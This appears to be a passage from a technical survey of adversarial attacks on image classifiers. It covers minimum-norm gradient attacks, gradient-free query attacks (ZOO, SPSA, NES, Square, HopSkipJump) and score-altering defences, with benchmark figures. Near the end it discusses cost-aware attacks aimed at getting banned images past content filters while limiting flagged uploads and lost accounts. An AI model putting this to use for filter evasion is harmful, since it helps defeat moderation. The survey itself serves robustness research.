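DDN (decoupled direction and norm) takes the distance out of the objective. The gradient decides only the direction of the perturbation, and a separate rule sets its length ε. Each step has four parts:

1. Take a step of length α up the gradient of the cross-entropy:

$$\tilde\delta = \delta + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x J(x+\delta, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x+\delta, y)\|_2}$$

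2. If the model misclassified $x+\delta$, shrink ε to $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$. Otherwise, grow it to $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$.
3. Rescale the perturbation to the new length:

$$\delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\frac{\tilde\delta}{\|\tilde\delta\|_2}$$

4. Clip the pixels to the valid range.

Suppose $\delta$ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, already fools the model. With α = 0.5, γ = 0.05 and a gradient pointing along the first pixel, the step gives (1.1, 0.8). Rescaling this to the new length of 0.95 gives (0.77, 0.56), which is 5% shorter than $\delta$ and points more towards the first pixel.

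Near the boundary, the attack alternates between success and failure. One shrink and one growth multiply the perturbation length ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so it still falls by 0.25% every two steps. DDN can use the cross-entropy loss that worked poorly for Carlini and Wagner because the size of the gradient has no effect. The attack would still fail if the gradient were rounded to exactly zero, as on a distilled network.

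Rony and colleagues compared the average ℓ2 sizes of untargeted attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Time for 1,000 ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, nine values of c, up to 10,000 steps each | 0.154 | 0.469 | 35 hours |
| Carlini–Wagner, one c, up to 100 steps | 0.173 | 0.986 | 5 minutes |
| DeepFool | 0.180 | 0.380 | not reported |
| DDN, 100 steps | 0.150 | 0.383 | 10 minutes |
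| DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.148 | 0.362 | 99 minutes |

The full Carlini–Wagner search found smaller perturbations than DDN on MNIST, but by less than 5%. On ImageNet, its perturbations were still far from the smallest after 35 hours of computation.

DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN. It uses the margin loss, and it shortens a perturbation that exceeds ε but does not stretch one that falls short. Until the first success, it sets the radius by adding the dual-norm estimate of the remaining distance to the current length:

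$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{m(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla m(x+\delta)\|_q}$$

After the first success, FMN shrinks and grows ε as DDN does, but γ decreases during the run so that the swings die down.

Pintor and colleagues gave each attack about 1,000 forward passes per run and kept the best of several runs per image. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the median distance was 1.23 for FMN, 1.71 for DDN and 4.22 for Carlini–Wagner, which had to divide its passes among the values of $c$. The distances were much closer on their CIFAR-10 network, at 0.61, 0.64 and 0.67. *HO-FMN* (2024) keeps FMN's two-part loop and tunes its settings automatically.

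### Adjusting the trade-off during the run

PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) keeps the penalty but changes its weight at every step. Matyasko and Chau describe this as a game between two players. One changes the perturbation to reduce the distance and the penalty. The other raises the penalty's weight while the model is still correct and lowers it once the model is wrong. A run of 500 steps, plus another 500 to refine the result, replaces the nine separate optimisations.

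PDPGD also handles norms that have no useful gradient, by applying a shrinking rule after each gradient step on the penalty. For ℓ1, the rule moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the perturbation (0.30, −0.05, 0.12) becomes (0.20, 0, 0.02). For ℓ0, the rule deletes changes below a threshold and leaves the rest alone, so the same perturbation becomes (0.30, 0, 0.12).

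Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, instead replace the ℓ0 count with a smooth approximation:

$$\|\delta\|_0 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The sum therefore has a gradient the attack can follow, but minimizing it tends to leave many tiny changes that a true ℓ0 count would include. After each step, σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. It raises τ when the image is misclassified and lowers it otherwise.

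Cinà and colleagues point out that σ-zero has no trade-off constant to search for. The trade-off remains, but σ-zero controls it largely through τ, where Carlini–Wagner uses $c$.

### What "iterative, gradient-based, ℓ2" leaves out

An ℓ2 version of BIM has the same three labels as Carlini–Wagner, but it answers a different question, because it works within a fixed budget. The success rate of Carlini–Wagner is almost meaningless without the distances, as Rony and colleagues' results for three MNIST networks show:

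| Training | Carlini–Wagner success | Average ℓ2 size | Accuracy at ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100% | 1.40 | 42.1% |
| Adversarial, Mądry and colleagues | 100% | 2.08 | 73.0% |
| Adversarial, on DDN examples | 100% | 2.52 | 88.0% |

The attack always succeeded, but the networks differ greatly in robustness. Mądry and colleagues trained their network on ℓ∞ examples, so comparing the networks in ℓ2 favours the third one. Only the last column can be compared with the result of a BIM run.

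Even that column overstates robustness if the attack misses smaller perturbations that also cause errors. When Rony and colleagues kept the smallest perturbation that Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool or DDN found for each image, the second network's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 67.3%.

The label "iterative" also leaves out the search over $c$. A run with one fixed $c$ performs only one round of that search and can fail because $c$ is too small. A full description would be "Carlini–Wagner, minimum-norm, ℓ2, untargeted, κ = 0, nine values of c, up to 10,000 steps each".

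## Estimating gradients from outputs: ZOO and SPSA

ZOO and SPSA estimate gradients from the model's confidence scores by perturbing the input slightly and measuring how the scores change. They therefore don't need the model's weights, which the Carlini–Wagner attack uses to compute its gradients.

### Measuring a slope with two queries

To estimate how a loss $f$ changes with pixel value $i$, the attacker submits the image twice, once with that value slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered:

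$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 at coordinate $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is a small number. This is a symmetric, or two-sided, finite difference. For $f(x) = x^3$ at $x = 1$, where the true slope is 3, $h = 0.1$ gives (1.331 − 0.729)/0.2 = 3.01. A one-sided difference uses $f(x + h)$ and $f(x)$ instead, and gives (1.331 − 1)/0.1 = 3.31. It is less accurate but needs about half the queries, because every coordinate reuses the same $f(x)$.

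The two-sided method needs two queries per coordinate, so a full gradient takes 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit, 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 536,406 for an Inception-v3 input, which has 268,203 coordinates. Backpropagation needs only two passes. Chen and colleagues say one evaluation of Inception-v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a graphics card. At 10 milliseconds each, the queries for a single gradient would take about an hour and a half if run one after another, and an iterative attack may need hundreds of gradients.

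### How ZOO works

ZOO keeps the Carlini–Wagner objective, which adds the squared ℓ2 distance to a weighted margin loss. The margin loss uses logits, which a black-box attacker can't see, so ZOO uses the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\max\Big(\log p_y - \max_{j \ne y} \log p_j,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

This is the same loss in a different form. The cat photograph from the first section had logits of 2 and 1 for its top two classes, and probabilities of 0.665 and 0.245. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 1, as the logits do, because the softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same sum. An attacker with accurate probabilities therefore doesn't need the logits.

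ZOO doesn't wait for a full gradient before it moves. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Pick 128 coordinates at random.
2. Estimate the slope along each one with $h$ = 0.0001, using 256 queries.
3. Update those 128 coordinates and leave the rest alone.

The update can use Adam or Newton's method, which also needs the curvature:

$$\hat h_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - 2f(x) + f(x - h e_i)}{h^2}$$

In the $x^3$ example, the estimate is 6, which is the true second derivative. Estimating the second derivatives takes only one extra query per iteration, for $f(x)$, because all 128 coordinates share it. The Newton step divides the slope by the curvature, so the attack moves further where the loss curves less. If the curvature is zero or negative, ZOO takes an ordinary gradient step. Chen and colleagues found that Adam was usually faster than Newton's method and gave smaller perturbations.

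On MNIST, ZOO had to drop the tanh function that the original attack uses to keep pixel values valid, and clipped the values instead. Many MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, where tanh is almost flat, so the measured differences were lost in rounding error.

Even with small batches, 268,203 coordinates are too many, so ZOO uses three more techniques on large images:

- **A reduced search space.** The attack searches for a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, enlarges it to 299 × 299 by interpolation and adds it to the full-size image. A full gradient estimate now takes 6,144 queries, 87 times fewer than before. The drawback is that the attack can only produce smooth perturbations, and none of these may work.
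- **Staged enlargement.** When progress stalls, the attack enlarges the search space to 64 × 64 pixels and later to 128 × 128, keeping the perturbation it has found so far.
- **Importance sampling.** In the larger spaces, the attack picks coordinates more often from regions where the perturbation has already changed a lot. These tend to be near the main object, and pixels at the edges usually matter less.

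### What ZOO achieved

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the original Carlini–Wagner attack and with the same attack on a surrogate. They trained the surrogate by Papernot and colleagues' method, and gave it the same architecture as the target. The average ℓ2 size of the perturbations is in brackets:

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
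|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, with the weights | 100% (1.48) | 100% (2.01) | 100% (0.18) | 100% (0.38) |
| ZOO, Adam | 100% (1.50) | 98.9% (1.99) | 100% (0.20) | 96.8% (0.40) |
| ZOO, Newton | 100% (1.52) | 98.9% (2.06) | 100% (0.24) | 97.0% (0.54) |
| Carlini–Wagner on a surrogate | 33.3% (3.61) | 26.7% (5.27) | 25.3% (2.97) | 5.3% (5.74) |

On these small images, ZOO did almost as well as the white-box attack and far better than the surrogate, but this comparison leaves out the number of queries. Bhagoji, He and colleagues report in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* that ZOO uses about 1.5 million queries per image on MNIST and 510,000 on CIFAR-10. Training the surrogate took a few thousand queries in total, and the attacker could then use it on any number of images.

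Chen and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with 150 ImageNet photographs, using only the 32 × 32 search space and 1,500 iterations. The untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of them with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 1.20, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them with an average of 0.37. Each black-box run took about 20 minutes and 384,000 queries, which is fewer queries than one full gradient estimate would need. They fixed the constant $c$ at 10 because searching for it would have taken too much computation, and this probably explains part of the larger perturbation.

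They tested the other techniques on one hard case, a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. The target class was "grand piano", to which the network gave a probability of 0.0006%. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling it first succeeded at iteration 17,403, and without staged enlargement it failed. A test on a single image can't show how much each technique helps in general.

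### How SPSA works

ZOO spends each pair of queries on one coordinate. SPSA changes every coordinate at once. Uesato and colleagues use it to lower the margin loss $f$ within an ℓ∞ budget, starting from a random point:

1. Draw $K$ random directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$. Each is a list of +1s and −1s, with a coin toss for each coordinate.
2. For each direction, query the model at $x + \delta v_k$ and $x - \delta v_k$, where δ is a small number, and compute

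$$\hat g_k = \frac{f(x + \delta v_k) - f(x - \delta v_k)}{2\delta}\, v_k$$

3. Average the $K$ estimates.
4. Take a step against the average. Uesato and colleagues use Adam for this step.
5. Project the result back into the budget, and return to step 1.

The function $f = 3x_1 - x_2$ has gradient (3, −1). Along the direction (1, 1), the two outputs differ by 4δ. Dividing by 2δ gives a slope of 2, and multiplying by the direction gives the estimate (2, 2). Along (1, −1), the outputs differ by 8δ, so the slope is 4 and the estimate is (4, −4). The mean of the two estimates is (3, −1), the exact gradient.

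Neither estimate is right by itself, and the first has the wrong sign for $x_2$. The errors cancel in the average because the two directions are perpendicular, but randomly drawn directions may not be. Half the time, two independent draws fall on the same line. They then give the same estimate, since (−1, −1) gives the same result as (1, 1), so the average is either (2, 2) or (4, −4).

Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step, δ = 0.01 and at most 100 steps. With two queries per direction, a full run takes about 1.6 million queries, although many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps. They chose these settings to find adversarial examples reliably rather than to save queries.

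### The noise in a random estimate

For coordinate $i$, each SPSA estimate is the true slope $g_i$ plus all the other slopes with random signs. The extra terms average out to zero over many directions, but with $K$ directions their typical size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\neq i} g_j^2}$$

If all $n$ slopes have the same magnitude, the noise is $\sqrt{(n-1)/K}$ times as large as the slope that the attacker wants to measure. For an image with 268,203 coordinates, this gives:

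| Directions | Queries per step | Noise divided by slope | Correct signs | Share of the best ℓ∞ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 256 | 46 | 50.9% | 1.7% |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 5.7 | 56.9% | 14% |
| 268,203 | 536,406 | 1.0 | 84% | 68% |

The last column is the gain from a step along the estimated signs, as a share of the gain from the exact signs. Random directions are a poor way to get an accurate gradient, because with as many queries as the last row uses, the attacker could measure every coordinate separately and get nearly all the signs right.

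Random directions have an advantage over ZOO because even a very rough gradient estimate is useful. With 128 directions, which take 256 queries, a step along the signs of the estimate moves all 268,203 coordinates, and about 4,700 more of them move in the right direction than in the wrong one. With the same number of queries, ZOO moves only 128 coordinates, all in the right direction. Under ℓ∞, random directions therefore make about 37 times as much progress per step.

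This advantage disappears under ℓ2. If both attackers take a step of the same ℓ2 length, their expected gains are about equal, because most of the random method's step is noise. SPSA therefore suits ℓ∞, while ZOO's coordinate updates are less of a disadvantage under ℓ2, the norm it was designed for.

Some later attacks estimate only the signs of the gradient's components. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports that noisy sign information is enough for a successful attack and introduces an attack that searches for the signs directly.

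### NES

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated gradients with natural evolution strategies (NES). They drew each entry of a direction $u$ from a normal distribution and queried the model at $x + \sigma u$ and $x - \sigma u$, where σ corresponds to δ. NES starts from a different goal, improving the average score over noisy copies of the image, but its formula has the same form as SPSA's.

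SPSA's general formula divides by each entry of the direction, while NES multiplies by it. Dividing by normally distributed entries could make the estimate extremely large, because some are very close to zero. For entries of +1 and −1, the two operations give the same result. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) found that the choice of distribution had little effect on the attack's success.

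Ilyas and colleagues used the estimate as the gradient in PGD, following its sign at each step. They attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries. At the time, the image service Clarifai charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack of this length would have cost about $22, and one that needed a million queries about $2,400.

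The estimator can also work with less information. When the model returned only the top class and its probability, Ilyas and colleagues started from an image of the target class. They moved it towards the original in stages, keeping the target as the top class and using NES to raise its probability. This attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the model returned only a label, they replaced the missing score with the share of noisy copies of the image that the model still labelled as the target. The success rate was 90%, but the median rose to 2.7 million queries.

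### SPSA, NES and ZOO compared

Uesato and colleagues compared the three methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. The target was ResNet-50, with 75% accuracy before the attack, and the ℓ∞ budget was 2/255. Each attack had up to 300 steps. The batch size is the number of finite differences per step, and the other figures are the network's accuracy after the attack:

| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
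| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

(The original table's caption calls these figures success rates, which would reverse the result.)

SPSA and NES performed about equally well, and ZOO was much weaker. But Uesato and colleagues ran ZOO without the reduced search space or importance sampling that Chen and colleagues added for ImageNet. With a batch of 256, ZOO could make only 76,800 coordinate updates in 300 steps. At ResNet-50's usual input size of 150,528 coordinates, that leaves at least 49% of them unchanged. The ℓ∞ budget also favoured methods that change every coordinate.

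On CIFAR-10, all three reduced accuracy to 0% within 32,768 queries, so the gap depends heavily on image size. Uesato and colleagues thought the choice of gradient-free optimiser was relatively unimportant. That is reasonable for SPSA and NES, but not for ZOO in its basic form on large images.

For the same total number of queries, attacks with larger batches took longer to find their first adversarial examples but succeeded more reliably in the end.

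### One-step attacks with estimated gradients

A gradient-free attack can also take a single step. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the gradient of the margin loss with two-sided differences and then took a single FGSM step along its signs. They also ran an iterative version, which repeats the estimate at every step. These are their untargeted results, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, including CIFAR-10 figures from the later version of the paper:

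| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST queries | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 92.9% | 1,568 | 86.0% | 6,144 |
| One step, pixel values in groups of 8 | 61.5% | 196 | 66.8% | 768 |
| Iterative | 100% | 62,720 | 100% | 61,440 |
| Iterative, pixel values in groups of 8 | 98.4% | 8,000 | 99.0% | 7,680 |
| SPSA | 96.7% | 8,000 | 88.0% | 7,680 |

Estimating the gradient barely reduced the one-step attack's success rate. In targeted tests on the same two networks, the attack with estimated gradients succeeded 29.9% and 23.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% and 23.5% for FGSM with the exact gradient of the same loss.

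Grouping saves queries by changing eight randomly chosen pixel values together and giving each the average slope. If two grouped values had slopes of 3 and −1, both would get a slope of 1, which has the wrong sign for the second. Unlike a one-step attack, an iterative attack can correct such errors because it draws new groups at every step. The grouped one-step attack did worse than an FGSM transfer attack from another network. The transfer attack used no queries and succeeded on 80.8% of MNIST images and 76.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

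Bhagoji and colleagues found a better way to reduce the number of queries in the one-step attack. They measured slopes only along the 100 directions in which MNIST digits vary most, and succeeded on 88.1% of images with about 200 queries per image. Finding these directions requires a set of images that resembles the training data.

The choice of loss mattered greatly. With cross-entropy, the one-step attack's success rate was only 51.6% on MNIST and 49.1% on CIFAR-10. A confident network's probabilities barely change when one pixel changes, so the attackers had to use a difference of $h$ = 1, the full range of a pixel on MNIST.

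Bhagoji and colleagues also reported that a single step of SPSA does not reliably produce adversarial examples. They used one random direction per step, which gives little information about the gradient, as the noise calculation above shows. Uesato and colleagues averaged thousands of directions, which helps to explain why they found SPSA much more reliable.

### What changes when the gradient is an estimate

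Each of these attacks has a close relative that uses backpropagation:

| Exact gradient | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|
| FGSM | Bhagoji and colleagues' one-step attack |
| PGD | SPSA and NES |
| Carlini–Wagner | ZOO |

SPSA resembles PGD with the margin loss, but it estimates the gradients and uses Adam to take its steps. When a model's gradients are informative, PGD with exact gradients should find nearly every adversarial example that SPSA finds, with far less computation. A tester who has the weights therefore runs SPSA mainly to check whether the exact gradients are misleading. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) planned this check for their own network in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*.

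An estimated gradient can be misleading too, because a finite difference approaches the exact slope as $h$ shrinks, even if that slope points the wrong way. Bhagoji and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples. FGSM succeeded on 2.9% of images, and the one-step attack with finite differences succeeded on 2.8%. Adding a small random change to the image first raised the finite-difference attack's success rate to 32.2%, so the problem lay in the gradient at the original image.

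SPSA is less exposed to this problem because it measures over a larger distance, changing every coordinate by 0.01, whereas ZOO changes one coordinate by 0.0001. Uesato and colleagues suggest that such finite changes can reveal more than the exact gradient when the loss surface is very uneven. ZOO is therefore a weaker check than SPSA for this purpose, even though both are called "gradient-free".

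Both kinds of estimate also depend on precise scores. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded a model's probabilities to two decimal places, none of their attacks, run with the same settings, succeeded more than 28.0% of the time. Rounding hides small changes in the probabilities from the attacker, but the adversarial examples still exist.

### What current attacks need

The query counts for ZOO, SPSA and NES are now mainly of historical interest. *Prior Convictions* (2018) introduced the Bandit attack, which needs fewer queries because it uses the fact that gradients tend to be similar across successive steps and neighbouring pixels. Other attacks estimate only the signs of the gradient's components or, like the Square Attack, use random search.

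Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, ran several of these attacks with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. These are the untargeted results for an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Norm | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | ℓ∞ | 98.0% | 186 |
| Sign | ℓ∞ | 99.0% | 230 |
| Square | ℓ∞ | 99.4% | 112 |
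| Bandit | ℓ2 | 82.7% | 546 |
| Square | ℓ2 | 87.8% | 466 |

On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ Square Attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images with an average of 134 queries, and Bandit fooled it on 87.1% with 252. The averages exclude failed attacks, so they understate the number of queries needed where success rates are lower. The attacks were also allowed large perturbations, up to 0.05 in ℓ∞ and, on CIFAR-10, 1.0 in ℓ2. These figures aren't directly comparable with ZOO's, because ZOO keeps shrinking the perturbation after it succeeds. Even so, an attacker who only needs to cause an error within such limits now needs hundreds of queries, whereas ZOO used hundreds of thousands.

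Javeri and colleagues also propose a defence against these attacks. It alters the probabilities the model returns so that the gradient an attacker estimates points away from the true one. On CIFAR-10, it cut Bandit's ℓ∞ success rate from 98.0% to 28.1% and the Square Attack's ℓ2 success rate from 87.8% to 4.2%. The defence does not change the classifier or the class it predicts, so an attacker who looks only at the label would notice no difference.

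## Attacks that search with scores or labels alone

An attacker can attack a model without estimating gradients by guessing a change to the image and checking the model's scores or labels to see whether it helped.

### Square Attack

Random search proposes a random change and keeps it if the loss falls. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, made it efficient through their choice of proposals. Their ℓ∞ version lowers the margin loss as follows:

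1. Add vertical stripes to the image, each one pixel wide. In each stripe, move every colour channel up or down by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, toss a coin and set all its values in the square to either ε above or ε below the original.
3. Clip the pixels to the valid range and query the model. Keep the change if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.
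4. Stop if the model misclassifies the image. Otherwise return to step 2, shrinking the squares on a fixed schedule.

Throughout the search, every coordinate differs from the original by exactly ε, except where clipping applies, so the attack only has to find the right signs. The best ℓ∞ step for a linear model has the same form.

In the earlier linear example, the margin is 0.9 and the gradient is (3, −1, 0.5). With ε = 0.25, an attack might start by raising all three coordinates, which gives a margin of 1.525. Lowering the first one instead gives 0.025, so the attack keeps that change. Lowering the second as well gives 0.525, so the attack undoes it. Lowering the third gives −0.225, which is an error and the lowest margin within the budget. The search took four queries and did not estimate the gradient. On a real image, each square changes many coordinates together, and the attack keeps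 the change if it lowers the margin overall.

The schedule halves the squares' area at set points. A first square that covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image is 50 pixels wide. The width falls to 35 after 10 steps, 13 after 1,000 and 3 after 8,000. Large squares make fast progress early, and small ones refine the result.

Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks process images in small patches, and they chose stripes because they found these networks especially sensitive to them. In the ℓ2 version, all coordinates share one budget, so the attack erases the perturbation in one window and uses the freed budget in another.

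On ImageNet, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best previous ℓ∞ attack of its kind. It also beat some white-box attacks on standard benchmarks and later became part of the AutoAttack test suite.

### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used an evolutionary method called differential evolution to find a single pixel to change. Each candidate is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The attack starts with 400 random candidates. It makes each new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two old ones to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one if it lowers the true class's probability further. Each generation of 400 requires 400 queries.

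The one-pixel attack is gradient-free, iterative and ℓ0. It can change only one pixel, but by any amount. Su and colleagues reported success on 68.36% of test images from the version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle, and on 16.04% of ImageNet test images. The Kaggle result does not carry over to the original CIFAR-10 test set, for which *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives success rates of only 22.6% to 35.2%, depending on the network.

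As with the other norms, a network that resists one-pixel attacks may still be vulnerable to ordinary ones, and vice versa, as *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out.

### Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump

With labels alone, an attacker can't see whether a small change to the original image has helped, because the label usually stays the same. The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise. At each step, it tries a random move that brings the image slightly closer to the original, and keeps the move if the model still misclassifies the result. It also adjusts its step size to follow the boundary between right and wrong answers.

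The final perturbations were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks, but the attack discards every rejected move and needed over 100,000 queries on ImageNet. Google's Cloud Vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so that many queries would have taken almost an hour per image.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the rejected moves as information. Each round of their attack has four parts:

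1. **Find the boundary.** Test the midpoint between the misclassified image and the original, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the gap about a thousandfold.
2. **Estimate the direction.** From the boundary point $x'$, try $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and average them with signs:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x' + h u_b)\,u_b$$

Here $\phi$ is 1 if the model misclassifies the image and −1 if it doesn't, and $h$ is a small distance.

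3. **Step along the estimate**, further into the misclassified region. If the step lands on a correctly classified image, halve it and try again.
4. **Return to the boundary** by bisecting the line to the original again. The new boundary point is usually closer to the original than the last one.

Suppose moving in the direction (3, −1) leads most directly to an error. The random direction (0.6, 0.8) also leads to an error, so it is kept. The direction (−0.6, 0.8) doesn't, so it is reversed to (0.6, −0.8). The average of the two is (0.6, 0), which is only 18 degrees from (3, −1). Averaging more directions would reduce this angle.

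HopSkipJump is therefore gradient-free in terms of access, because it uses no backpropagation, but it does estimate gradients. The Boundary Attack has the same access but does not estimate gradients. *Back in Black* reports that HopSkipJump beat the Boundary Attack on defended MNIST models when both had the same number of queries.

Both are minimum-norm attacks. HopSkipJump also has an ℓ∞ version, which steps along the signs of the estimated gradient. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, with exact gradients and under smoothness conditions, their ℓ2 update approaches a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest adversarial example has this property, but points farther away can have it too, so the attack may miss the smallest perturbation.

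### Why labels cost more queries than scores

The direction estimate itself is not the main reason. For a linear model with $n$ coordinates, the cosine between the true direction and an estimate from $B$ random directions is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + n/B}} \;\text{ with scores}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi n/(2B)}} \;\text{ with labels.}$$

For a 224 × 224 colour image and 10,000 directions, this gives 0.25 with scores and 0.20 with labels. An attacker with only labels needs π/2 (about 1.6) times as many directions to match one with scores.

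The larger disadvantage is that labels are informative only near the boundary. An attacker with scores can start at the original image and learn something from almost every query, whereas one with only labels has to start far away, use queries to reach the boundary, and return to it after every step. The small distance $h$ also has to shrink as the number of coordinates grows, or the boundary's curvature will distort the estimate.

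Published figures differ partly because the attacks are designed for different goals. The Square Attack stops at the first error within its budget, while HopSkipJump keeps shrinking the perturbation until it runs out of queries.

### Comparisons on the same models

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, ran five score-based attacks on undefended networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries in successful attacks:

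| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100%, 115 | 100%, 261 | 100%, 74 |
| SignHunter | 100%, 213 | 100%, 274 | 100%, 314 |
| Bandit | 100%, 213 | 100%, 338 | 99.6%, 428 |
| NES | 99.5%, 347 | 99.0%, 548 | 99.3%, 1,406 |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6%, 371 | 85.3%, 497 | 79.2%, 1,615 |

SignHunter searches for the gradient's signs, and ZO-signSGD estimates the gradient and follows its signs. The Square Attack was the fastest on every network, with its largest lead on ImageNet. Most of these attacks succeed almost every time with a limit this generous, so query counts distinguish them better than success rates do.

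A much larger comparison comes from Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, who tested 29 query-based attacks with shared code. They ranked these attacks by success rate and number of queries, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet as their main example:

| Access | Best random search | Best gradient estimation without a surrogate | Best overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Square Attack | SignHunter | MCG, which uses surrogates |
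| Labels | RayS | not singled out | CISA, which uses a surrogate |

The overall winners had more resources than the others, so they are not necessarily better search methods. The first two columns are the relevant ones for an attacker without a surrogate.

Zheng and colleagues also found that some images were hard for every query-based attack, mostly because they lay far from the boundary. Attacks on ConvNeXt-T and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 generally took more queries and had lower success rates than attacks on ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Query counts from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the networks and the images are similar.

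### When some queries cost more than others

A query count gives every query equal weight, even though some have worse consequences for the attacker. Someone trying to get a banned image past a content filter may lose an account after a few flagged uploads, while unflagged uploads carry almost no risk. About half the queries in an ordinary label-only attack are flagged, because bisection and sampling random directions around a boundary point both produce images on each side of the boundary.

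Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, adapted both operations to a setting in which a flagged query costs $c$ times as much as an unflagged one:

- **The search** tests a point only $1/(c+1)$ of the way from the misclassified end, instead of the midpoint. With $c$ = 4, about one query in five is flagged. With $c$ = 1,000, ordinary bisection costs about 2.5 times as much as this search.
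- **The direction estimate** takes its samples around a point slightly inside the misclassified region. Fewer of them are flagged, and each flagged one gets more weight in the average.

They compared attacks at equal total cost on two ImageNet networks. These are the median ℓ2 distances for HopSkipJump, with the approximate number of queries that the ordinary attack can afford:

| Cost of a flagged query | Total cost | Queries in the ordinary attack | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
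|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150,000 | 3,000 | 4.66 and 4.21 | 2.16 and 2.06 |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 500 | 23.7 and 22.5 | 12.3 and 10.7 |

At a cost of 100, the change brings the median distance below 3.0, the usual ℓ2 budget for ImageNet. At a cost of 1,000, it halves the distance but leaves it far above that budget, so a high query cost gives some protection.

Earlier "stealthy" attacks did not count unflagged queries against the attacker. Salmani and colleagues calculate that a stealthy version of HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If the attacker loses an account after ten flagged posts and opens another after 2,400 posts, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400.

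### Three defences that alter the scores

Three defences from 2026 change the scores that a model returns but not the label. They can keep attackers who rely on scores from finding adversarial examples, but an image that fools the undefended model still fools the defended one.

All the attacks in the papers' main experiments use scores:

| Defence | Attacks tried | Query limit | Adaptive attacks | Label-only or white-box attacks |
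|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit Scaling | six | 10,000 | averaging repeated queries | none |
| Dashed Line Defense | Square Attack | 2,500 in ℓ∞, 1,500 in ℓ2 | three changes to its acceptance rule | none |
| Gradient confusion | four | 1,000 | averaging, reversing direction | none |

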